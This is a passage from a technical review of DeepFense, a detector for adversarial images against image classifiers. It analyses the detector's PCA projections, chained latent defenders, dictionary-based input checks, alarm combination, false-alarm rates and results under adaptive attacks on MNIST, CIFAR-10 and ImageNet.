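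The two CIFAR-10 results are compatible if the effect depends on the attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel used fast-gradient images, in which every pixel changes by up to 10/255. Such changes spread into many components that hardly vary in natural photographs. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They also produced adversarial digits that differed from the originals only in the leading components, so an attack does not have to change the last ones.

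For large photographs, Jere, Herbig and colleagues instead ran PCA within each image, treating its 224 rows of pixels as the data points (*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, 2020). They rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components until the network's predicted class changed, then recorded the number of components, $k$, and the predicted probability, $p$, at that point. If a wrong label depends on low-variance components, it should change after only a few are removed. They tested three ImageNet networks against DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack, using 100 adversarial images for each of the nine network-attack combinations and 128 normal images. A classifier trained on the $(k, p)$ values from one combination was right 94.81% of the time on that combination, and the average detection rate on the others was 93.36%.

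Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes and called the original results "highly optimistic". A linear classifier on the $(k, p)$ values reached 99% test accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 64% to 81% against the fast gradient sign method, 58.5% to 79.5% against projected gradient descent, and about 84% against DeepFool.

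Their explanation for the Carlini-Wagner result also makes that result weaker evidence about components. The attack raises the wrong class just above the correct one and then stops. Taking the network's second choice for the full image recovered the correct label in 96.4% of cases, without any PCA. Images this close to a class boundary may switch back after almost any disturbance, so an early switch does not show that the adversarial change lay in the removed components. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) uses this sensitivity by randomly disturbing a CIFAR-10 image along its least significant components to test whether it is close to a boundary. The paper also criticises an earlier method for discarding those components, arguing that they contain useful information and that losing it may raise the false-alarm rate.

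More recent work suggests that attackers have a wide choice of directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then estimated how many dimensions such images occupy from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, using the participation ratio:

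$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimensionality equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is spread equally across them. Natural images of a class scored about 10, while the images that the network accepted as that class scored about 3,060 out of 3,072. So the region that a network assigns to "cat" extends in nearly every direction, which would explain why some part of it lies close to any other image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to attack. However, the sampled images began as noise, so the experiment maps what the network accepts, not the path that a small attack takes from a photograph.

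An attacker can also do damage inside the retained subspace. Steunou and colleagues show that how far a small change to every pixel can move a component's coordinate depends on how widely the component spreads its weights. A component with equal weights on all 784 MNIST pixels has weights of 1/28, and an attack that shifts each pixel by 0.1 moves its coordinate by 2.8. If the component used only 49 pixels, with weights of 1/7, the coordinate would move by 0.7. On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they found that classifiers behind sparse components lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks than classifiers behind ordinary PCA. This reasoning does not apply directly to a latent defender, because an attacker cannot set activations one by one.

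### Where attacks change the activations

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), Li and Li examined a network's activations before building a cascade of classifiers on the outputs of its convolutional layers. Adversarial images had smaller extremes and standard deviations than normal images along the first 500 to 700 principal components of the activations, and larger ones along the last 1,000 to 1,500. A projection that keeps only the leading components would discard the second difference. The first might still be detectable, because an activation that shrinks towards the overall average also moves away from a class centre that lies further out.

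Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, separated the information that identifies a class from the information that reveals an attack. They applied PCA to the 512 final activations of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with the first nine components, the same as with all 512. With components 10 to 512 it reached only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Those later components were nevertheless almost enough to detect attacks, as the AUC of a variance-scaled detector shows:

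| Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet | All components | Components 10 to 512 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.953 |

These detectors had advantages over a latent defender because they combined scores from all layers and learned how to weight them from examples of the same attack. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the leading and later components more directly on out-of-distribution images, giving the CIFAR-10 network house numbers from SVHN. With the final layer alone, the AUC was 0.881 for the first nine components and 0.941 for the rest. Plain Euclidean distance scored 0.893, which they attribute to its low sensitivity to components with little variance.

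The cut after nine components removes more variance than the one in DeepFense. Kamoi and Kobayashi's first nine components explain about 70% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99% would also keep many of the later ones. Plain distance would still give those later components little weight. The results therefore suggest that DeepFense discards useful evidence, but they don't show how much.

The answer may also differ for a retrained defender, because an alarm can arise in two ways that depend on different directions. If an attack fools only the main model, the alarm comes from the gap between the centres of the true and predicted classes. The projection preserves this gap because it lies almost entirely along the leading components. If the attack also fools the copy, the only remaining sign may be an unusual position around the wrong centre, and the projection can remove part of that evidence.

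## From distance to alarm with one or many defenders

A latent defender raises an alarm if the projected activation lies too far from the centre of the class that the main model predicted.

### Setting the threshold with a percentage

The operator chooses a security parameter, the percentage of normal training images that the defender should reject. To convert this into a distance, Rouhani and colleagues count how many normal images lie within each radius of a class centre, then pick the radius that leaves out the chosen percentage. Each class has its own threshold in each defender, so a scattered class gets a larger radius than a compact one. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so a setting of 1% leaves out roughly the 60 furthest from their class centre, and 5% leaves out roughly 300.

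In a Gaussian class with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, for example, 99% of members lie within 4.82 of the centre and 95% within 4.28. Raising the share of normal images rejected from 1% to 5% therefore shortens the radius by only 11%. If an attack shifts activations by 4 in one direction, the stricter setting raises the detection rate from about 58% to 79%. If the shift is 8, both settings detect almost every adversarial image, and the stricter one only adds false alarms.

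The percentage applies to the training images, which fine-tuning has already pulled towards their centres. New images tend to lie further out, so the actual false-alarm rate can be higher than the setting. For example, a single MNIST defender set to 1% rejected 2.9% of normal test images. The main model can also misclassify a normal image, in which case the defender compares it with the wrong centre and may raise an alarm. This counts as a false alarm even though it stops a wrong answer from reaching the user.

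Changing the setting requires no retraining, because only the radius changes. In the 2017 preprint, Rouhani and colleagues present this as an advantage over defences that must retrain the main model to adjust the level of security. The preprint applied the percentage to an estimated probability instead of a distance, so its boundary was a contour of equal probability, which can follow the stretched shape of a class. A fixed radius gives a sphere. Both boundaries can reject the same number of normal images, but the sphere cuts off more of the long ends of a stretched class and lets in more points beside its narrow middle.

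### Training further defenders in a chain

With a single latent defender, an attacker has only one extra network to fool. DeepFense can place several defenders at the same layer, but copies with the same weaknesses would add little protection, so the designers try to make them negatively correlated. Javaheripi (2023) defines this to mean that deceiving one defender raises strong suspicion in the other, and vice versa. The definition appears in *Holistic Algorithm and System Co-Optimization for Trustworthy and Platform-Aware Deep Learning*, a thesis that partly reprints the journal version of CuRTAIL.

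The designers build the chain in four steps.

1. They train the first defender on normal images.
2. For each training image $x$ with true class $y^*$, they calculate which pixel changes would most rapidly increase the squared distance between its activation $f_n(x)$ in the current defender and the centre of its true class:

$$\eta = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\|C^{y^*} - f_n(x)\|_2^2 .$$

3. They add this change to the image and clip the pixels to their valid range, giving $\text{clip}(x + \eta)$.
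4. They train the next defender to place the altered images near the centre of their true class, then repeat the process from that defender.

Suppose an attacker wants the system to accept a 4 as a 9. To fool the first defender, the attacker must push the activation away from the centre for 4s, probably with changes similar to $\eta$. The second defender has learned to keep 4s with such changes near its own centre for 4s. Since the main model now predicts a 9, the second defender measures a large distance from the centre for 9s and raises an alarm. Rouhani and colleagues therefore expect fooling all the defenders at once to require a larger change to the image.

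A simple linear model shows how much larger. Suppose that fooling either of two defenders alone takes a change of length 1 in that defender's most sensitive direction. If the two directions are at an angle $\varphi$, the shortest change that fools both has length

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)} .$$

The required length is 1 if the directions coincide, 1.41 if they are at a right angle and 2 if they are at 120°. Above 90°, the correlation is negative, and a change that helps against one defender hurts against the other. With 16 defenders whose directions are all at right angles, the required length would be $\sqrt{16} = 4$, but in adaptive attacks on MNIST the measured increase stayed well below a factor of two.

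The training procedure may explain part of the shortfall. It sets each defender against its immediate predecessor and imposes no direct requirement on defenders further apart, so the third could share a weakness with the first. The size of the change also varies from image to image. By the chain rule,

$$\eta = 2J^\top\big(f_n(x) - C^{y^*}\big),$$

where $J$ describes how the activation responds to each pixel. An image whose activation is already at its class centre has $\eta = 0$, so the next defender receives it unaltered. The images that best fit their class therefore do the least to make the defenders differ.

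Strictly, only the first defender in the chain is trained without adversarial samples, although the journal version of CuRTAIL claims this for all the defenders. Later defenders train on the altered images, which Javaheripi describes as adversarial samples of the previous defender. These differ from the usual kind because they target a defender and need not change the main model's prediction.

### Checking the image with a dictionary of patches

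An attacker might still find a change that moves the activations to the centre of the wrong class in every latent defender, however many there are. The input defender is meant to reduce this risk by testing how well the image can be rebuilt from patches typical of the predicted class.

The designers cut 30 random patches from each training image, measuring 7 by 7 pixels for MNIST and SVHN, 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10 and 16 by 16 for ImageNet. For each class $i$, they place the patches side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z^i$ and learn a dictionary $D^i$ with 225 columns by minimising

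$$\frac{1}{2}\|Z^i - D^iV^i\|_2^2 + \beta\|V^i\|_1 .$$

The matrix $V^i$ holds the amount of each dictionary column that goes into each patch. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large amounts, which drives most of them to zero. Every dictionary column must have length 1, because otherwise making the columns longer and the amounts smaller could bring the second term arbitrarily close to zero.

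For a new image, the input defender uses the dictionary of the predicted class to rebuild each non-overlapping patch by orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the dictionary column that best matches the patch, fits it to the patch and subtracts the fit. It then picks the column that best matches the remainder, refits the patch using all the columns chosen so far, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of columns, usually five. This search takes up most of the input defender's running time.

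The limit on how many columns can be used is essential because an MNIST patch has only 49 pixels, so a dictionary with 225 columns could probably rebuild any patch perfectly if it could use enough of them. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels and the dictionary columns are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The patch $(0.3, 0.4)$ is exactly half of the third column, so one column rebuilds it without error. If an attacker changes the patch to $(0.34, 0.37)$, the best single column is still the third, and it leaves an error of $(0.04, -0.03)$. Using a second column would remove the error that reveals the attack.

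The input defender scores the reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}(\text{MAX}) - 10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher value means a better reconstruction, and the defender flags an image that scores below the threshold for its predicted class. In the DeepFense paper, the security parameter sets this threshold as a percentile, as it does for the latent defenders. For the experiments in the 2017 preprint and the journal version, however, the designers set the threshold so that every training image passed. A single badly rebuilt training image can then fix the threshold for its whole class, which makes the input defender lenient.

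In tests on MNIST, Rouhani and colleagues found that adding an input defender to a latent defender helped most against the fast gradient sign method, which changes images more than the other attacks they tested. Suppose the input defender's dictionary rebuilds a normal digit with a mean squared error of 0.001, which gives a score of 30 decibels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error if the dictionary reproduces none of the change, and the score falls to 19.6 decibels. A change with half the Euclidean length adds only 0.0025, and the score falls to 24.6 decibels.

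On MNIST, the input dictionaries helped mainly when the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by more than about 0.25, while the latent defender also caught much smaller changes. The 2017 tests used changes of up to 0.5. For the 2018 tests, Rouhani and colleagues chose changes too small for a person to notice, at most 0.2. The input defender is therefore most useful against changes that people are also more likely to see. It protects less against the subtle changes that motivated the defence, because a small change to the pixels may be enough to move the activations to the wrong centre.

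The input defender makes gradient-based attacks harder to design because its step-by-step choice of columns is not differentiable. Rouhani and colleagues therefore left it out of their adaptive tests to keep the comparison with other defences fair.

### Combining the alarms

Each defender gives a yes-or-no verdict $d_n$, which is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. DeepFense combines the verdicts with the noisy-OR rule from statistics:

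$$P(\text{adversarial}) = 1 - \prod_{n=1}^{N}(1 - P_n)^{d_n} .$$

The reliability $P_n$ is the probability that an image is adversarial if defender $n$ has flagged it, so $1 - P_n$ is the probability that the alarm is false. The rule treats the alarms as independent and multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance that they are all false. A defender that doesn't flag the image contributes a factor of 1, so the missing flag never counts as evidence that the image is normal. The system raises the final alarm if one minus this product is at least 0.5.

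| Reliabilities of the defenders that raise an alarm | Calculation | Result | Final alarm |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.64 | Yes |

To estimate the reliabilities, the designers run each defender on normal training images and on adversarial images made from them, then divide the number of correct alarms by the total number of alarms. The combined system therefore depends on adversarial examples even if the individual defenders do not. In the DeepFense paper, the adversarial images come from several attack algorithms. Javaheripi instead adds a multiple of the gradient of the main model's loss to each image, and calls the estimate "attack-agnostic". This avoids tuning the estimate to a particular published attack, but the altered images still resemble those produced by the fast gradient sign method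 more than those produced by careful optimisation.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the exact reliabilities will rarely matter. Suppose a defender flags 10 of 1,000 normal images and 500 of 1,000 adversarial ones. Its reliability is $500/510 = 0.98$, so its alarm alone is enough. A reliability below 0.5 would mean that most of its alarms in the estimate were false, which is unlikely at a security parameter of 1% or 5% unless the defender misses nearly every attack. If all the reliabilities are at least 0.5, the rule raises the alarm whenever any defender does.

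An attacker then has to fool every defender, as Rouhani and colleagues intend, but false alarms also accumulate. If 16 defenders each reject 1% of normal images, together they reject 1% if they all reject the same images and 16% if no two reject the same image. If their errors are independent, they reject $1 - 0.99^{16} = 14.9\%$. Making the defenders disagree about attacks could also make them disagree about normal images, which would push the total towards 16%.

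The output is also hard to interpret as a probability, because each reliability depends on the mix of images used to estimate it. The same defender, which catches half of the adversarial images and flags 1% of the normal ones, would be correct in only about 5% of its alarms if one image in 1,000 were adversarial. A score of 0.98 therefore does not mean the image is 98% likely to be adversarial. A threshold of 0.5 may still suit an operator who cares more about missed attacks than false alarms.

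In the magazine article, Rouhani and colleagues use "security parameter" for the cut-off on this combined score, so a higher value should produce fewer alarms. But in their results, false alarms increase with the security parameter, as they would if it were the percentage of training images rejected.

The 2017 preprint used a weighted average instead of the noisy-OR rule. By default, each latent defender's weight was proportional to its layer's Spectral Energy Factor, which measures how unevenly the layer stretches its inputs, and the weights summed to 1. The combined latent score was then averaged with the input defender's score. Setting the weights this way requires no adversarial examples, but averaging weakens an alarm raised by only one defender. For example, if two layers have factors of 0.6 and 0.3, their defenders' weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If only the second layer's defender raises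 an alarm, the latent score is 1/3 and the overall score is 1/6. With 16 defenders at the same layer, a single alarm would add only 1/16 to the latent score, which would defeat the purpose of having one defender catch what another misses.

For the main results in the preprint, Rouhani and colleagues used one latent defender and one input defender, and counted an image as adversarial if either raised an alarm, so they did not test this average.

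## Detection rates and wrongly rejected images on the standard benchmarks

A system with one latent defender and one input defender wrongly rejected about 4% to 6% of normal images on MNIST and 15% to 21% on CIFAR-10 when it caught 95% of adversarial images. Rouhani and colleagues report these figures in the 2017 preprint for an attacker who has the main model's weights but does not know the defenders exist. These conditions favour the defence, because attackers who know about the defenders can target them as well.

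The networks were also small by current standards. The main MNIST model had three dense layers. For ImageNet, Rouhani and colleagues used an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and trained it on only ten classes.

### False alarms at a given detection rate

To measure the trade-off between detection and false alarms, Rouhani and colleagues varied the latent defender's security parameter from 0% to 100% while keeping the input defender's threshold fixed. They counted an alarm from either defender as a detection. The table gives the false-alarm rate at four detection rates.

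| Dataset and attack | 90% detected | 95% detected | 98% detected | 99% detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 1.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | 2.84% (error) |
| MNIST, JSMA | 2.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 2.8% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 8.1% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 8.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% | 33.0% |
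| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 12.0% | 17.9% | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 12.0% | 17.9% | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet (ten classes), fast gradient sign | 14.2% | 26.8% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet (ten classes), DeepFool | 8.1% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet (ten classes), Carlini-Wagner | 7.9% | 7.9% | 14.0% | 21.3% |

The 2.84% false-alarm rate for 99% detection in the first row cannot be right. A threshold that catches 99% of the attacks also catches 98% of them, so the false-alarm rate for 98% detection could not be higher, but it is listed as 12.4%. The correct figure may be 28.4%, since every other entry has one decimal place. JSMA has no ImageNet row because generating a single image took more than 20 minutes.

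Many of the false-alarm rates recur because they depend only on the threshold and the normal images. The 4.2% that appears three times for MNIST probably comes from the same threshold each time. An operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will come, so the worst row for each dataset matters most. Detecting at least 95% of the adversarial images from every attack in the table means wrongly rejecting 5.9% of normal images on MNIST, 21.1% on CIFAR-10 and 26.8% on ImageNet. Detecting at least 98% raises these rates to 12.4%, 62.9% and 60.7%.

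### AUC with 16 defenders

In their magazine article, Rouhani and colleagues report the AUC for 16 latent defenders at the second-to-last layer, without an input defender. For ImageNet they used only one latent defender, because the network and the attacks required so much computation.

| Dataset and number of defenders | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Basic iterative method |
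|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 16 defenders | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 defenders | 0.911 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet (ten classes), 1 defender | 0.881 | – | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.820 |

The differences between datasets are larger than they look from the AUC alone. If the suspicion scores of normal and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.996 corresponds to catching about 92% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.911 to catching about 34%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real scores may not follow bell curves.

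These results are not directly comparable with the 2017 false-alarm rates because the 2018 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used different main models and attack settings. For the fast gradient sign method, the largest change per pixel fell from 0.5 to 0.2 on MNIST and to 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the defenders did best against JSMA and DeepFool, which normally stop once the label has changed. They did worse against the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which take a fixed number of steps whether or not the label has changed. The Carlini-Wagner attack falls in between. It can also go well past the decision boundary, because its confidence setting specifies how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. The DeepFense tests on CIFAR-10 used confidence values from 0 to 70, while the 2017 tests stayed below 1.

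This pattern may arise because an image just across the boundary has activations between two clusters, where a defender flags it, while a stronger attack moves them further into the wrong cluster. If so, attackers could evade detection more often by overshooting the boundary, even without knowing that there are defenders. Rouhani and colleagues do not break the AUC down by attack strength, so the table is not enough to confirm this. On MNIST, the scores are too close to show a clear pattern.

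### Why some datasets are harder

Rouhani and colleagues attribute the lower AUC on CIFAR-10 to its higher dimensionality. An MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so under the "rarely explored regions" hypothesis, training on CIFAR-10 leaves more of the space uncovered.

The 2017 results for ImageNet fit this explanation poorly. Those images have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10, and the latent defender checked 1,024 activations instead of 100. Yet catching 95% of DeepFool images required a false-alarm rate of only 8.1%, against 17.9% on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave a similar result. For the fast gradient sign method, the false-alarm rate was higher on ImageNet, but the attack's settings also differed, with changes of 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel on ImageNet and 0.05 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

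The similarity of the classes may matter more than the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 includes both cats and dogs, while ImageNet classes such as tench and water tower have little in common. Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence for this in *Ptolemy*, using a different detector that traces the neurons that contribute most to a network's answer. The typical sets of neurons for different classes overlapped by an average of 61.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 36.2% for ten random ImageNet classes. They used different networks for the two datasets, but a third network gave 37.6% on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to how alike the CIFAR-10 classes are.

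Attacks are harder to detect when classes share much of their internal representation. The ten-class ImageNet results may therefore be too optimistic for the usual 1,000-class task, which includes many closely related categories.

### An outside comparison

Gan and colleagues also compared their detector, Ptolemy, with DeepFense on CIFAR-10. The least accurate version of Ptolemy beat the 16-defender version of DeepFense by an average of 0.11 in AUC. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, they report an AUC of 0.96 for Ptolemy and 0.93 for DeepFense.

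Gan and colleagues took DeepFense's accuracy figures from the original papers and reimplemented the system only to measure its speed and energy use. They also state that DeepFense used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whereas the DeepFense paper describes a plain convolutional network. Differences between the main models could account for some of the gap.

The average gap of 0.11 is also incompatible with the magazine article's results. The article's five CIFAR-10 scores average 0.935, and adding 0.11 would give 1.045, above the maximum AUC of 1. Gan and colleagues must have used lower figures for DeepFense, perhaps from the charts in the DeepFense paper, although their figure for the Carlini-Wagner attack matches the article's 0.929. The comparison suggests that Ptolemy was the better detector on CIFAR-10, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

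The 2021 journal version of CuRTAIL again covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Javaheripi, whose thesis partly reprints it, reports that adding defenders improved detection on every dataset. Since this work comes from the same group, it does not show whether other researchers would get the same results.

### The effect of refusals on accuracy

Rouhani and colleagues' claim that the defence costs no accuracy holds for the main model's labels, but not for the answers that users receive.

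On CIFAR-10, the defenders reject 17.9% of normal images when set to catch 95% of DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner images. Suppose the main model classifies 90% of normal images correctly. The effect on users then depends on how many of the rejected images the model would have classified correctly.

| Which normal images the defenders refuse | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
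| All the misclassified ones, plus some others | 82.1% | 0% | 17.9% |
| The same share of both kinds | 73.9% | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Only correctly classified ones | 72.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |

Even in the best case, the share of images that get a correct answer falls by 7.9 percentage points. The actual result probably lies between the first two rows, because the defenders are more likely to reject a normal image when the main model misclassifies it. The published false-alarm rates combine rejections of correctly classified and misclassified images, so we cannot tell from them how often the defenders prevented an ordinary mistake.

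Refusing an image is usually less harmful than misclassifying it, because the user knows something is wrong. How much less depends on what happens next. A service that sorts photographs could pass refused images to a person, but if 17.9% of normal images were refused, that person would have to look at more than one in six of them. A self-driving car has to respond to a road sign within moments, even if the classifier refuses the image.

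A fair comparison between a detector and a more robust model would count the normal images that the detector wrongly rejects. If robust training makes a model misclassify an extra 5% of normal images, and a detector rejects 5% that the main model had classified correctly, both leave the same number of images without a correct answer. The detector still has the advantage that its failures are visible and the operator can change their number without retraining.

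### How many alarms are real

The value of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the defenders catch 95% of attacks and wrongly reject 17.9% of normal images. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial and the defenders catch 950 of them. They also reject 178,821 of the 999,000 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

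$$\frac{950}{950 + 178{,}821} = 0.53\%,$$

or about one in 190.

The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of attacks, using the false-alarm rates for catching 95% of Carlini-Wagner images.

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Real alarms on MNIST (4.2% false alarms) | Real alarms on CIFAR-10 (17.9% false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 37% |
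| 1 in 100 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.53% |

Gan and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, which they describe as common practice. This is a sensible way to measure detection and false-alarm rates, but a far larger share of alarms will be real in such a test than in a system that is rarely attacked. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Even on MNIST, the lowest false-alarm rate in the 2017 results is 1.1%, with only 90% of adversarial images detected.

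The defenders can still be useful as a filter when most of their alarms are false. In the CIFAR-10 example, they accept about 820,000 inputs, of which 50 are adversarial, which lowers the share of attacks from one in 1,000 to about one in 16,400. An operator who can easily discard or recheck about a fifth of the inputs might find this acceptable.

The defence is weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the defenders, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defenders work, only that some images are refused and others are not. Limiting repeated attempts from the same source would help, but that protection is separate from the detector.

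### False alarms with more defenders

Adding latent defenders increases the number of normal images rejected. In the DeepFense paper, Rouhani and colleagues give false-alarm rates on MNIST for 1 to 16 latent defenders at two security parameter values. The table compares these rates with those expected if every defender had the same false-alarm rate as the first, their errors were independent, and one alarm were enough to reject an image.

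| Latent defenders | 1% setting, measured | 1% setting, if independent | 5% setting, measured | 5% setting, if independent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 11.1% | 16.2% | 24.9% |
| 8 | 7.8% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 43.6% |
| 16 | 8.4% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 68.1% |

For example, the last independent figure for the 1% setting is $1 - (1 - 0.029)^{16} = 37.6\%$, and the measured rate is less than a quarter of that. At the 5% setting, the measured rate is about two-fifths of the independent figure, but the system still rejects 2,760 of the 10,000 test digits. An operator who read the setting as the overall rejection rate would expect about 500.

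Part of this excess occurs even with a single defender, because the thresholds come from the training images. Setting them on separate normal images would bring one defender's false-alarm rate close to the chosen percentage, but the rate would still rise with more defenders.

The gap between the measured and independent rates suggests that the defenders mostly reject the same normal images. At the 1% setting, 16 defenders reject about as many normal images as three independent ones would, and at the 5% setting about as many as four or five would. This overlap is plausible because the defenders share an architecture and starting weights, so an oddly written digit may lie far from its class centre in all of them. Digits that the main model misclassifies would also tend to set off every defender, but they can explain only a small part of the 8.4%, since even simple convolutional networks misclassify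 only about 1% of MNIST digits.

Two other explanations are possible. Later defenders may each reject fewer normal images than the first, or some defenders may have a reliability below 0.5 in the combining rule, so their alarm alone would not reject an image. Each defender's individual false-alarm rate would distinguish these explanations from overlap, which the combined rates cannot do.

Overlap keeps false alarms down, but it could also mean that the defenders miss the same attacks. On SVHN's house-number photographs, however, the AUC rose from 0.76 with one defender to 0.96 with eight, so the additional defenders must have reacted differently to attacks, at least when the attacker was not trying to fool them.

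## Attackers who know the defenders are there

In a 2018 magazine article, Rouhani and colleagues reported that when attackers targeted the latent defenders as well as the main model, one defender stopped fewer than half of the attacks on MNIST. Sixteen defenders stopped 66% or 84%, depending on the security parameter.

### What an adaptive test has to show

An adaptive attacker can search directly for images that the classifier mislabels and the defenders don't flag, instead of relying on luck to avoid detection.

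Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines what a detector must achieve against every possible attack. If the system $f$ either names a class or refuses the image, its robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \text{refuse}\}\}\Big].$$

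This is the share of images on which the system fails. It fails on an image $x$ if it refuses or mislabels the unaltered version, or if any altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ gets a wrong label without an alarm. A system that flags 9,999 altered versions of an image but mislabels one without an alarm still fails on that image.

Nobody can try every altered version of an input, so a test can only show that the risk is at least a certain size. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that weak attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a vulnerable network look robust. They propose a test that slightly modifies the network to find out whether an attack is too weak. They estimate that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences worked as well as claimed.

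Tests against attackers who don't know about the defenders can greatly overstate how well a defence works. In the 2017 tests on MNIST, the defenders caught 90% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner images with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. In the 2018 adaptive test, one latent defender with a false-alarm rate of 2.9% stopped only 43%. The 2017 tests used a different main model and included an input defender, so the attacker's knowledge may not account for the whole drop.

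In the 2017 preprint, Rouhani and colleagues gave reasons to expect that an informed attacker would face a harder task, such as the need to fool every defender at once, but they did not test the defence against an adaptive attack.

Adaptive tests were still uncommon, so the DeepFense group did more than most of its contemporaries by including one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences with an adaptive test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as resistant to fully informed attackers, but without proof. Their attacks reduced six to roughly 0% accuracy and partly broke a seventh.

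### The adaptive test on MNIST

Rouhani and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the main model and the latent defenders, and left out the input defender. They used the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack with a strategy similar to the one in *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks” are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). MagNet is an earlier defence that uses autoencoders to clean images.

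The table gives the share of attacks that failed and the Euclidean length of the change to the image, relative to an attack on the main model alone.

| Latent defenders | Attacks stopped, 1% setting | Relative change, 1% setting | Attacks stopped, 5% setting | Relative change, 5% setting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 43% | 1.04 | 46% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 53% | 1.11 | 63% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.12 | 69% | 1.28 |
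| 8 | 65% | 1.31 | 81% | 1.63 |
| 16 | 66% | 1.38 | 84% | 1.57 |

At the 1% setting, the first four defenders provide nearly all the increase in attacks stopped, and the next twelve add two percentage points. The later defenders help more at the 5% setting, but using all 16 also rejects over a quarter of normal digits, and about one attack in six still succeeds.

At the 5% setting, the required change falls from 1.63 to 1.57 between 8 and 16 defenders. If any one alarm is enough to reject an image, a change that gets past all 16 defenders also gets past the first eight, so the smallest successful change for a given image cannot shrink. The fall probably comes from the way the average works. With 8 defenders, 19 of every 100 attacks succeed, and with 16 only 16 do. If the average covers only successful attacks, and the three that no longer succeed had needed a change of 1.95 on average, the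 fall follows without any attack becoming easier:

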